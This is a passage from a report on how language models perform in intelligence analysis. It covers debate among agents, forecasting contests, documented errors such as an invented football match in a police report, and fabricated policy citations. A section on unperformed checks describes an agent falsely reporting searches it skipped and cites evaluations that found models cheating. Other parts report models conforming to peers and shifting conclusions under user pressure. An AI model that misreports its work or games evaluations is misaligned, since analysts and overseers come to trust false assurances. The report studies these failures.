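GPT-4 recorded more facts when it worked step by step, but it found fewer than a third as many hypotheses as it did without a procedure. The test covered only one plot and one model, so the exact figures matter little. An analyst could still get both benefits by first asking for hypotheses without a procedure, then using a step-by-step procedure only to collect the evidence for and against each one.

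Earlier models also had trouble connecting facts into a larger story. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested models including GPT-4 on three exercises used to train analysts. Giving the models a structured memory that linked each new report to earlier ones helped them separate relevant reports from irrelevant ones, but their accounts of the plots remained superficial.

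### Models filling in the table

None of these experiments compared a model's completed ACH table with a known answer. Developers are still building software for comparing hypotheses. In a demonstration of *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes two competing judgments about the next five years, and the system helps her examine both against a collection of documents. Its designers evaluated it with worked examples and expert feedback. These methods can show that people find the display useful, but not that they reach better conclusions.

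The task in the worked example could be divided among a model, ordinary software and an analyst. The model can read the reports and estimate how likely each item would be under each hypothesis, with a reason. The software can then merge copies of the same report into one row and multiply the likelihood ratios, which avoids the crude count. The result depends heavily on the model's estimates. If the model gives the garrison appointment a ratio of 2 instead of 10, the final odds fall from 6.4:1 to about 1.3:1. To check the estimates, the analyst can run the model several times with the rows and columns in a different order. If the estimate for an item changes between runs, she should make that estimate herself.

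### Debate and devil's advocacy

A team of agents can also debate, with one defending the takeover hypothesis, another defending illness, and a third judging. The debaters are meant to expose each other's mistakes, but models often agree too soon. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) varied how agreeable the debaters and judges were. When they were too agreeable, debates ended in consensus before reaching the right answer, and accuracy fell below that of a single agent. Debaters and judges each caused distinct failures.

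*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when they reviewed their own answers separately than when they debated. Debate did harm in three ways, whose importance varied between models: agents conformed to their peers, the additional text disrupted sound reasoning, and the method for reaching a joint answer failed. The paper attributes the conformity largely to training that rewards models for being helpful and inadvertently discourages confrontation. The debates were unguided, so a debate with assigned roles or a mixture of models might do better, although different models can also share errors.

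These results support having each agent in a team record its answer and evidence before it receives anyone else's, and showing the analyst those first answers as well as the final one. If three of four agents first answered "illness" and all four ended with "takeover", she can check whether a new fact or repetition changed the result.

Assigning one agent to object prevents easy agreement, but a model told to attack a judgment will produce objections whether the judgment is weak or strong, so an analyst can't treat the mere presence of objections as evidence that the judgment is weak. Academic studies cited by Artner and colleagues found that a human devil's advocate does not necessarily make a group re-examine its assumptions, and sometimes increases the group's confidence in the view it already held. The group may feel that it has dealt with opposing views because it has heard objections.

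A real dissenter usually has a reason for disagreeing, such as a source whom colleagues have ignored, and keeps objecting until somebody addresses it. The American official who questioned the informant Curveball before the Iraq war sincerely doubted him. A model assigned to dissent imitates this behaviour and will argue the opposite case equally well if instructed. It can still find useful evidence, though. If the agent finds that the leader's brother now commands the garrison, that appointment is evidence against a coup regardless of why the agent looked for it.

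An agency can test whether a model's objections are informative by adding sound drafts to the planted-fault test described earlier. A useful model would find the planted faults and raise weaker objections to the sound drafts. If its objections to faulty and sound drafts were equally forceful, analysts would soon learn to ignore them.

### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

People who defend structured techniques as a record assume that the conclusion came from the written reasoning. The nine analysts who departed from their own tables showed that this is only partly true of people. A model may also write a complete table and then give a conclusion that the table does not support, much as one model in Huyut's sanctions experiment cleared people despite its own findings. Or it may settle on a conclusion early and fill in the cells to match, which is harder to detect because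 the table and the conclusion agree.

A table might not record the influence of pressure from the user. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data analysis, first with neutral instructions and then with instructions that pushed towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions often changed their conclusions the most under pressure. An agency that chooses a model by its score on ordinary tests could therefore end up with one that users can easily sway.

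An analyst can test whether the model's conclusion depends on the table by changing one thing at a time. Removing the garrison appointment from the worked example should change the odds from 6.4 to 1 for illness to about 1.6 to 1 for a takeover. If the model still concludes that the leader is ill, its answer did not depend on the table. She can also restore the item and add a sentence saying that the minister expects a takeover. That sentence is not evidence, so neither the ratings nor the conclusion should change. Having software calculate the conclusion from the ratings guarantees that the two agree, but the model may still have chosen the ratings to suit an answer it had already reached. The analyst therefore still has to check whether adding the minister's view changes the ratings.

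## How accurate are models' forecasts of political and economic events?

A record of many forecasts shows how good a forecaster is, whether a person or a model. Since 2024, models have competed against people in public contests to forecast elections, wars and interest rates, and the best models have caught up with the best people.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. For example, one analyst might give a coalition government a 70 per cent chance of surviving a budget vote, and another might give it 40 per cent. If the government survives, the first analyst scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.

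| Stated chance | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her questions. Answering 50 per cent every time earns 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports that early versions of GPT-4 did about that well. Because each error is squared, confident forecasts that turn out wrong are penalised heavily. An analyst who correctly believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.27 if she says 95 per cent to sound decisive.

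Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 100 events that a well-calibrated analyst calls 70 per cent likely, about 70 should occur. Good calibration alone is not very useful. If governments survive 80 per cent of budget votes, an analyst who says 80 per cent every time will be well calibrated and get a Brier score of 0.16 without ever identifying a government in trouble. To add anything, a forecaster has to score better than someone who always gives the base rate, which is the usual frequency of such events.

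Turning a probability into a word loses information. A minister who would evacuate an embassy only above 70 per cent cannot tell what to do from ICD 203's "likely", which covers 55 to 80 per cent, and a fall from 78 to 57 per cent between two assessments would not change the word. If the reader takes "likely" to mean the middle of the range, 67.5 per cent, the expected Brier score of forecasts that were really 80 per cent worsens from 0.160 to 0.176. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman and colleagues, 2018) found that rounding nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made them less accurate. An agency that uses a model can avoid most of this loss by keeping the original number on file.

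### Contests between models and people

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest for bots, which are agents that read a question, search for news and return a probability without human help. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' answers from the bots. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast and compared the two.

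The summer contest ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), a smaller gap than chance would usually produce between two equally good teams. A statistical tie does not prove that the teams are equal. In spring, when the professionals led by 1.25 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. People still held the top four places in the summer's individual ranking. The tie applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

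The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, so they showed no sign of catching up over that year. Nearly all of the gap then closed in the two contests of 2026.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. Metaculus's own bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the site's tests. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first time one had won (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). These results are weaker evidence than those from the contest between teams. Only 54 of the 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so rank partly depends on how many questions an entrant answers. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company,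 compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate over many questions. Half its questions come from data series such as exchange rates and counts of violent incidents, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Its scale gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always saying 50 per cent. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these standings for October:

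| Forecaster | ForecastBench score |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |

A forecaster who was 31 percentage points off on every question would score 68.9, so the best people and systems are both far from certainty.

The top system in July, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The bottom row of the table suggests that an agency that gives its staff a general chatbot will get less accurate forecasts. This difference may not last, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind.

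A serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the models are answering different ones now. The organisers acknowledge this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. They adjust for difficulty, but say the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and they planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time limits and without teams, which probably lowered their scores. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but its own research supports the value of teams.

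For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the prompt also includes the price or crowd forecast from ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, checked which entries improved on that number. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Most entries' scores on these questions therefore reflect the market's accuracy more than the model's.

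### Tests on past events

Live contests are slow because the events have to happen before forecasts can be scored. Developers often test models on past questions instead, but leaked answers can make a model look far better at forecasting than it is. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search tool may return an article written after the event or an older page that has since been updated. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore outcomes they had learned and models that had never learned them.

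A few leaked answers can change a ranking. If a system that would score 0.15 without leaks finds the answer to one question in ten, and scores 0 on those, its average improves to 0.135. In Lu's test, a gap of about 0.015 separated GPT-4.1 from o3, the best of 12 models. The Metaculus review cites leaks as a reason to doubt several claims that models had beaten top forecasters. In one case, a model narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, but the result did not hold up on a different set.

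To keep the models from having seen the answers, Lu used only questions about events after the models' training data ended. For 130 of the questions, a program also saved the news summaries on the day the question opened, so they could not include later articles. The models did about as well on those 130 questions as on the other 334, which suggests that leaked answers did not inflate the main result. An agency that tests a model on old assessments needs to take similar precautions, and to repeat them whenever the supplier replaces the model with one trained on later data.

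### Politics, economics and sanctions

Results differ on whether models forecast politics or economics better. In Lu's test, 11 of the 12 models did better on politics. For example, o3 scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics, where lower is better. Many of the political questions concerned the American election campaign, such as when the candidates would debate. The economic questions often split a figure such as inflation into narrow ranges, and Lu suspects that models handle such numbers badly.

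Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, found roughly the reverse. They gave leading models only the news available at each of 11 moments in the Middle East conflict between 27 February and 6 March 2026, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could check later. The models were more reliable on energy, trade and logistics than on what several governments were signalling to one another. The two findings are compatible if accuracy depends more on the structure of a question than on whether it is about politics. Forecasts of an election campaign can draw on its calendar and opinion polls, but the leaders in a war may not yet have decided what they will do. The ranking of subjects is tentative because the study examined reasoning in a single crisis.

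Scores for single subjects also rest on few questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without search access on 3,000 past market questions. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.216 that comes from stating the base rate every time. On the 34 geopolitical questions in that half, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored a much worse 0.229. Such a wide gap between two related models on so few questions is a reason not to choose a model by its geopolitics score. The overall scores show how little models achieve from memory alone. Even these scores may be too favorable, because the later period began before the training data of three of the four Claude models ended, so those models may have already seen some of the outcomes.

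AI forecasts of economic events face a stronger benchmark, because financial markets already provide forecasts. The Financial Times tested AI on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and Harford reports that it did no better and no worse than the market. According to Dominus, the system said it relied on market trackers, so it may have matched the market only by reading them correctly. A finance ministry gains little from a system that repeats market forecasts. It might gain more from AI forecasts of decisions by a small country's central bank, which few people trade on, but the Federal Reserve test cannot show this.

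None of these tests gives a separate score for sanctions, and a single score would mix easy questions with hard ones. Whether the European Union will renew an existing measure is easier to forecast than whether the target will give up a weapons programme, because only the renewal question has a deadline and a strong base rate.

None of the contests included a team of serving intelligence analysts with access to secret reporting. Superforecasters are an imperfect substitute, since they work from public material and many are not specialists in the countries concerned. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closest to a comparison with specialists. It sets three companies' AI forecasts beside those of experts, but it has expert figures for only six main events, too few to show who is more accurate.

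### People forecasting with a model's help

In practice, an analyst would use a model's forecast alongside her own. The Metaculus review cites a trial with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. Models have since become much better forecasters, so the figure is a poor guide to what an analyst would gain now. It also does not show how much of the gain came from people reasoning better and how much from their adopting the model's forecast.

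A language model can improve a forecast that is more accurate than its own. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) put 4,974 questions to four open models without search. Each question already had an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was about 25 per cent worse than that of the outside forecasts, but combining the two kinds of forecast improved on the outside ones by 3.35 per cent.

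For one model, the combination is a simple adjustment:

combined forecast = outside forecast + λ × (model's forecast − outside forecast)

If the market's forecast is 70 per cent, the model's is 55 per cent and the model's weight, λ, is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67 per cent. Software estimates λ from earlier questions with known answers. λ is positive if the market has tended to be too high when the model was lower and too low when the model was higher. If their disagreements don't help predict the market's errors, λ is zero and the model adds nothing to the combined forecast, even if its reasoning sounds clever.

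Two of the findings matter for analysts' work. The models contributed more where the market was thin or the crowd small, as is usual for questions about a provincial governor or a minor central bank. The benefit of combining forecasts fell by about half when the models received the outside forecast before making their own. An analyst who wants a second opinion should therefore get the model's forecast before entering hers, and write hers down before reading the model's.

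### What the contests leave out

Forecasting contests supply finished questions, so they do not test the tasking stage, when an analyst works out what to ask. In Good Judgment's trials, models wrote questions that had ambiguous conditions, depended on data that nobody collects, or missed the political context that would make them useful. Good Judgment published these results in April 2026, so newer models may do better.

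Forecasting contests also score the probability but not the explanation. Two forecasters who both say 70 per cent get the same score, even if one expects the coalition to survive because of fuel subsidies and the other because the opposition is divided. The minister needs to know their reasons, since only the first forecaster would change the forecast if the subsidies ended. De Neufville similarly argues that decision-makers in general need to know what would make an outcome more or less likely. Harford adds that people learn by producing a forecast, and a ministry that buys only the number misses that learning.

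Models in forecasting contests use public evidence, which is mostly honest because nobody gains much by deceiving a bot about topics such as car deliveries. In intelligence work, a model could forecast better than it does in contests if it has secret reporting, or worse if a foreign government is feeding it false information. Public contest scores are not enough to determine which would happen.

Rare shocks have little effect on an average score. Suppose two of 100 countries suffer a coup in a year. A model that gives every country no chance of a coup scores 0.02, which looks excellent even though the model missed both coups. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, so much of an entrant's score comes from events that traders consider nearly settled. Fast-moving subjects cause similar problems. Alexander notes that in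 summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. AI had solved one by November. One miss is weak evidence, because events with a 5 per cent chance do happen, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year.

Many contest questions resolve within weeks or months, and Metaculus does not require bots in its main contest to update their forecasts. But an analyst following a leadership struggle has to reconsider her estimate as each report arrives and recognize which reports should not change it.

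The largest omission for policy work is the effect of a decision. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best superforecasters.

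Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell the minister how sanctions would change the risk of war in this dispute. Suppose war follows within a year in 30 per cent of cases where a government imposes sanctions, and in 10 per cent of similar disputes where it does not. That would not show that sanctions triple the risk, because governments tend to impose them when relations are already collapsing. Nobody can observe the same dispute both with and without sanctions. An agent can at least obtain forecasts for both cases under many combinations of circumstances, changing only the sanctions within each pair, though no study has yet measured how well this works. The institute is testing the idea on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

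### Whether contest skill carries over

The first argument for using models now is their low cost. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest, the 15 best-performing bot makers spent about $1.40 per question, while Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. An agency could afford a model's forecast for every key judgment with a checkable outcome, update it nightly, and ask analysts to explain where they differ from it. Work on combined forecasts shows that a model's forecast can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the analyst's.

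Sceptics reply that models do best where data are plentiful, and that the questions that worry ministers most lack data. Recent results have weakened part of this argument. In April 2026 Good Judgment cited the superforecasters' clear lead on ForecastBench's market questions, 80.3 to 75.8, as evidence of what human judgment could still do. By July Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions. De Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks that much of what looks like judgment is a shortcut people take because they lack time for a full analysis.

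The rest of the sceptics' argument still stands, mainly because nobody has tested it in public. The evidence is good enough to justify using a model's forecast as a baseline on questions like those in the contests, which have public sources, a clear outcome and a deadline within months. It doesn't show how much to trust a model's estimate of a hostile leader's intentions when that estimate depends on two informants. An agency could measure this by having cleared analysts and a model on the same classified network separately record probabilities for the same questions before the outcomes are known. With about 100 questions, as in the Metaculus contests, the agency could detect a large difference in accuracy between them but not a small one.

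## What errors have been documented?

Forecasting contests count a model's wrong answers, but they do not show what happens when officials rely on a wrong answer in a government document. Investigators have examined one such case in detail, in which West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham in England, used Microsoft's Copilot while assessing the risk of a football match in 2025. Most of the other well-documented cases are policy papers that cite research that does not exist.

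### The West Midlands Police case

Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was due to host the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The police presented their view of the risk to the city council's safety advisory group, which advises on the conditions for such events. On 16 October the group decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend.

Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, explained in a letter to Parliament how Copilot was used. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager asked Copilot when Maccabi had last played in the UK and emailed the result to the silver commander, who noted it in his plan for the match. The manager briefed senior officers on the result on 17 September. In late October it reached the advisory group in a written report, which stated that Maccabi had played West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. The force's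 football officer had also searched Google, but nobody corrected the error in the seven weeks before the report went out.

Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure. The officer who ran intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report, though the force's most senior level approved it.

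The error came out because somebody leaked the report. The Sunday Times showed parts of it to the Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. The newspaper reported in November that the Dutch police did not recognise some of the claims. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. But another member of the force told Cooke's inspectors that a Copilot search had produced it, and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence on 12 January, three days after learning about the Copilot search. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, and cited evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

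The invented match did not cause the original ban, because the police had not mentioned it in the spoken briefings that led to the decision of 16 October. It appeared in the written report a week later, when the group was about to reconsider the ban. The police's account of the violence in Amsterdam mattered far more, and much of that account was also wrong.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found |
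|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 of the fans had links to Israel's armed forces | The report ran several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
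| 500 to 600 Maccabi fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Copilot was responsible for only part of this. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the Amsterdam claims also began with a Copilot query, but its account does not make clear which ones. Guildford admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The official Dutch reports, which the force had read, contradicted the claims about the river and the injured officers. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the assessment, because the police expected trouble from Maccabi's supporters and overstated the evidence for it.

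The West Ham match was the most obvious error in the report but one of the least important, because the case against the supporters would have read almost the same without it. The errors about Amsterdam all made the disorder or the fans look worse than they were, and a reader could not have found them by checking a fixture list.

The police watchdog, the IOPC, is investigating five people, including Guildford, who has since left the force (IOPC, 2026). One, a staff member, allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer. Officers' use of Copilot was still suspended in March (Police Oracle, *Police chief 'absolutely determined' to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban*, 2026). The inspectorate's final report recommended that chief constables check the quality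 of any intelligence product made with AI (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

### Policy papers with invented references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The department agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, according to letters in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025). Deloitte did not tell the department about these uses at the time.

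Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. Crawford had written a real book with a similar title. The report also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and it gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title. In questions to the department, a journalist said Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify a principle of software design, when Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. According to Newsday (2025), the report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

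Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and alerted the media. Deloitte's staff apologised and described the problem as poorly transcribed references. The department's first indication that AI had probably contributed was a letter from Deloitte to the finance ministry. The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised again and accepted that it had not followed its "appropriate review and oversight processes". The firm faced similar allegations in Canada a month later. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a study of the shortage of nurses and doctors, written for a provincial government, that cited several fake papers under real researchers' names.

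In May 2025, a US commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, published the "Make America Healthy Again" report. Reporters at NOTUS, a news site, contacted researchers whose work it cited. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, replied that she had not written it and that it was not real. Kennard and Manto (2025), in *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, count seven invented references. PolitiFact counts four invented titles and three cases in which the report misdescribed a paper's findings. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and would not say whether anyone had used AI. The errors look like those a language model makes, but nobody outside the government knows whether one was used or, if so, what it was asked to do.

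Both governments published corrected versions. Deloitte changed the references and the summary of the court case but stood by every finding and recommendation. The White House replaced five of the seven references with completely different ones and said that the errors did not "negate the substance". A conclusion can be right even if the source cited for it does not exist, but if replacing the source requires no change to the text, the conclusion probably did not rest on either source. Under the American sourcing rules described earlier, an endnote is supposed to identify what a judgment depends on, so an intelligence analyst who found a false one would have to reconsider the judgment as well as the reference.

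In 2026, the US health department issued new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and cited seven articles in its grant documents. HealthDay (2026) reported that two of the articles appeared to be invented and three others were not in the journals named. A coalition that included two county governments sued over the rules in July, and on 19 August a federal judge blocked the policy until he makes a final ruling (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he inferred this from their appearance, and the department has not explained how it produced them. The false references helped to stop a policy that was already in force, whereas in most of the other cases officials corrected a document.

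The same fault led South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, to withdraw a draft national policy on AI 16 days after its publication. His department wrote the draft, and the cabinet approved it before it was published on 10 April, according to Nozulela (2026). The news site News24 then found that some of the journals cited were fictitious, ITWeb (2026) reported. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, puts the share of invented academic references at 10 per cent or more. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, according to a statement quoted in *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (Peyton, 2026).

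These documents concern policing, welfare, health and technology. None assesses sanctions, a foreign economy or another country's armed forces, so they cannot show how often models cause errors in that work. Tests suggest what such errors might look like. In Huyut's sanctions experiment, models wrongly cleared about 2 per cent of the listed people they screened. In the SmartBook study, a model that searched the web wrongly wrote that Ukraine was using Iranian-made drones. If an official had relied on these results, the first error might have led a bank to pay a blocked person, and the second might have led a minister to accuse the wrong government.

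### Types of error

An analyst who knows what kind of error to expect can choose a suitable check. The table sorts the examples by type of error and includes some in which a person made the mistake.

| Type | Example | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Crawford's two nonexistent books | Search a library catalogue, or ask the named author |
| Real source misreported | Carney's article, cited for a principle of software design | Read the article |
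| Stale information | A model trained before the fall of Bashar al-Assad describes Syria's government | Compare the model's training date with recent events |
| Wrong entity | A police deployment in Paris becomes one in Amsterdam | Trace the figure to whoever first gave it |
| Check reported but not done | An agent says it searched a register that it never opened | Compare the claim with the log of the agent's steps |

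The West Ham match does not quite fit the first row, because Copilot invented an event, not just a document. It is still easy to disprove because football clubs keep complete lists of their matches. An invented private meeting between two ministers would be much harder to disprove.

Misreported sources are probably more common than invented ones, as SmartBook's weak citations suggest. A quick check also misses them. A reviewer who searches for Carney's article will find that it exists, though not under the cited title, and may stop there. The reviewer would have to read the article to learn that it does not support the sentence citing it.

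The stale-information example, from StateChat's move to an older model, is a known risk rather than a recorded mistake. Stale statements are hard to catch because they were once true, and many reliable sources may still confirm them. For example, a report that names last year's finance minister as the current one will match articles written before she resigned.

The clearest wrong-entity error in these cases seems to have been human. The Dutch commanders told inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing Paris, but the West Midlands report gave that number for Amsterdam. Models make the same kind of mistake when they confuse two people with the same name, as the OpenSanctions examples showed. In both cases the number or record is real, so confirming that it exists does not reveal the error.

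### Checks that an agent did not carry out

A false claim to have checked something is more dangerous than an ordinary mistake because it makes the reader less likely to check. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to search four company registers for a sanctioned person. One register is slow to respond, so the agent skips it and writes that all four searches found nothing. The analyst can't distinguish this report from one by an agent that searched all four. If the person's company is in the skipped register, she will clear it with more confidence than if she had used no agent.

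Published tests measure what is usually called cheating, where a model appears to complete a task in a way its users did not intend or allow. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

Some models may cheat more often than others, even among models from the same supplier. An agency that moves its staff to a cheaper model could receive more false reports without noticing any change in the prose.

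An agent may also cheat less often in ordinary analysis than in an evaluation, since a test that offers an easy shortcut will probably produce more cheating than routine work in which the honest route is just as quick. Some analytic tasks may resemble the tests more than others, however, because an agent could save time by skipping a slow database search or a 300-page report. Even if an agent cheated in only 1 per cent of tasks, an agency that ran 1,000 tasks a week would receive about ten dishonest results, with nothing in the text to mark them.

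Cheating also makes it harder for an agency to choose a model. A model can seem to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited a weakness in the test, so the model with the highest score may not be the best at the work.

People also give assurances they cannot support. Guildford told MPs that his force had "got to the bottom of" the West Ham error three days before he learned of the Copilot search. He had passed on an answer from his staff without asking how they knew, and the committee did not think he was lying.

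### Which errors come to light

Invented references dominate the public record of errors partly because they are easy to prove. A reader can search for the cited work online in a few minutes, and the supposed author can confirm by email whether they wrote it. Mistaken judgments can't be looked up this way, and a single outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong.

Documented cases can give a false impression of how common each type of error is. Suppose models put invented references into 20 government papers and mistaken judgments into 20 others, and outsiders expose 15 of the first group and one of the second. Someone who studied only the exposed cases would think invented references were 15 times as common as mistaken judgments, although the two were equally common.

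Secrecy hides errors of every type. The governments of Australia, South Africa and the United States had published the documents, so academics, journalists or litigants could check them line by line. The West Midlands report was not meant for publication and became public only because it was leaked. Outsiders do not see the sources of an intelligence assessment, so they could not look up an invented reference in one. Colleagues with clearance might find it, but they would have no reason to make it public and often would not be allowed to.

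An agency's silence about errors is therefore very weak evidence that it makes few. The public would hear almost nothing whether errors were rare or common.

People are also more likely to find errors when they have a motive to look. The football ban was a national controversy, and the American health documents had determined political opponents. A routine report on a minor country's budget may contain just as many false statements and never attract a critic. Finding a false statement in an intelligence assessment also does not show whether the model caused it, because a foreign government may have planted it.

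The cause of a known error can be uncertain. Officials and reporters now treat a nonexistent study as a sign of AI, but an exaggerated account of a riot looks like ordinary carelessness. In the West Midlands case, nothing in the sentence about West Ham identified Copilot as its source, and the force kept issuing denials for six weeks, until its own staff had explained what happened. Models have probably caused some errors that were blamed on people. A model can also be blamed for an error it didn't cause. According to HealthDay, The Washington Post found 21 dead links among the 522 footnotes of the first American health report, but links often stop working because a web page has moved.

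### Comparison with human error

Officials made serious errors long before they had language models, as in the British reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories. An agency would benefit from knowing whether a model adds to its staff's errors, replaces them with different ones, or removes some of them.

The documented incidents do not establish how often language models make errors. At least seven references in the American health report, about 1 per cent of its footnotes, were false. At least 10 per cent of the academic references in South Africa's draft policy were also false, and five of the seven articles cited in the teenage pregnancy documents were invented or missing from the journals named. But these documents became known because they were bad. Calculating a model's error rate would also require counting the papers that staff wrote with AI and got right, and nobody has published that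 number. There is also no comparable figure for human work, since Cooke, for example, did not examine how many false statements the same force's reports contained before it had Copilot.

In a trial at the Department for Business and Trade, staff analysed spreadsheets less accurately with Copilot than without it. This trial came closer to a fair comparison, but it tested office work and used a version of Copilot that is now old.

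An agency could get a better answer from its own files by drawing a random sample of assessments, some written with a model and some without. Reviewers who do not know which is which would then compare every statement with its source. This would measure invented sources, misreported sources and confused identities in both groups, without waiting for events to show which assessments were right. Measuring errors of judgment would still require a long record of forecasts.

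## In which directions are models biased?

Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction, so it does not cancel out when an agency averages many answers from a model. For example, a model might describe Russia's conduct more harshly than the same conduct by France. This is harder to catch than an invented reference, which a reader can look up, because every sentence in the model's draft may have a sound source. If hundreds of analysts use the same model, their work may all be biased in the same direction.

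### Exchanging the countries

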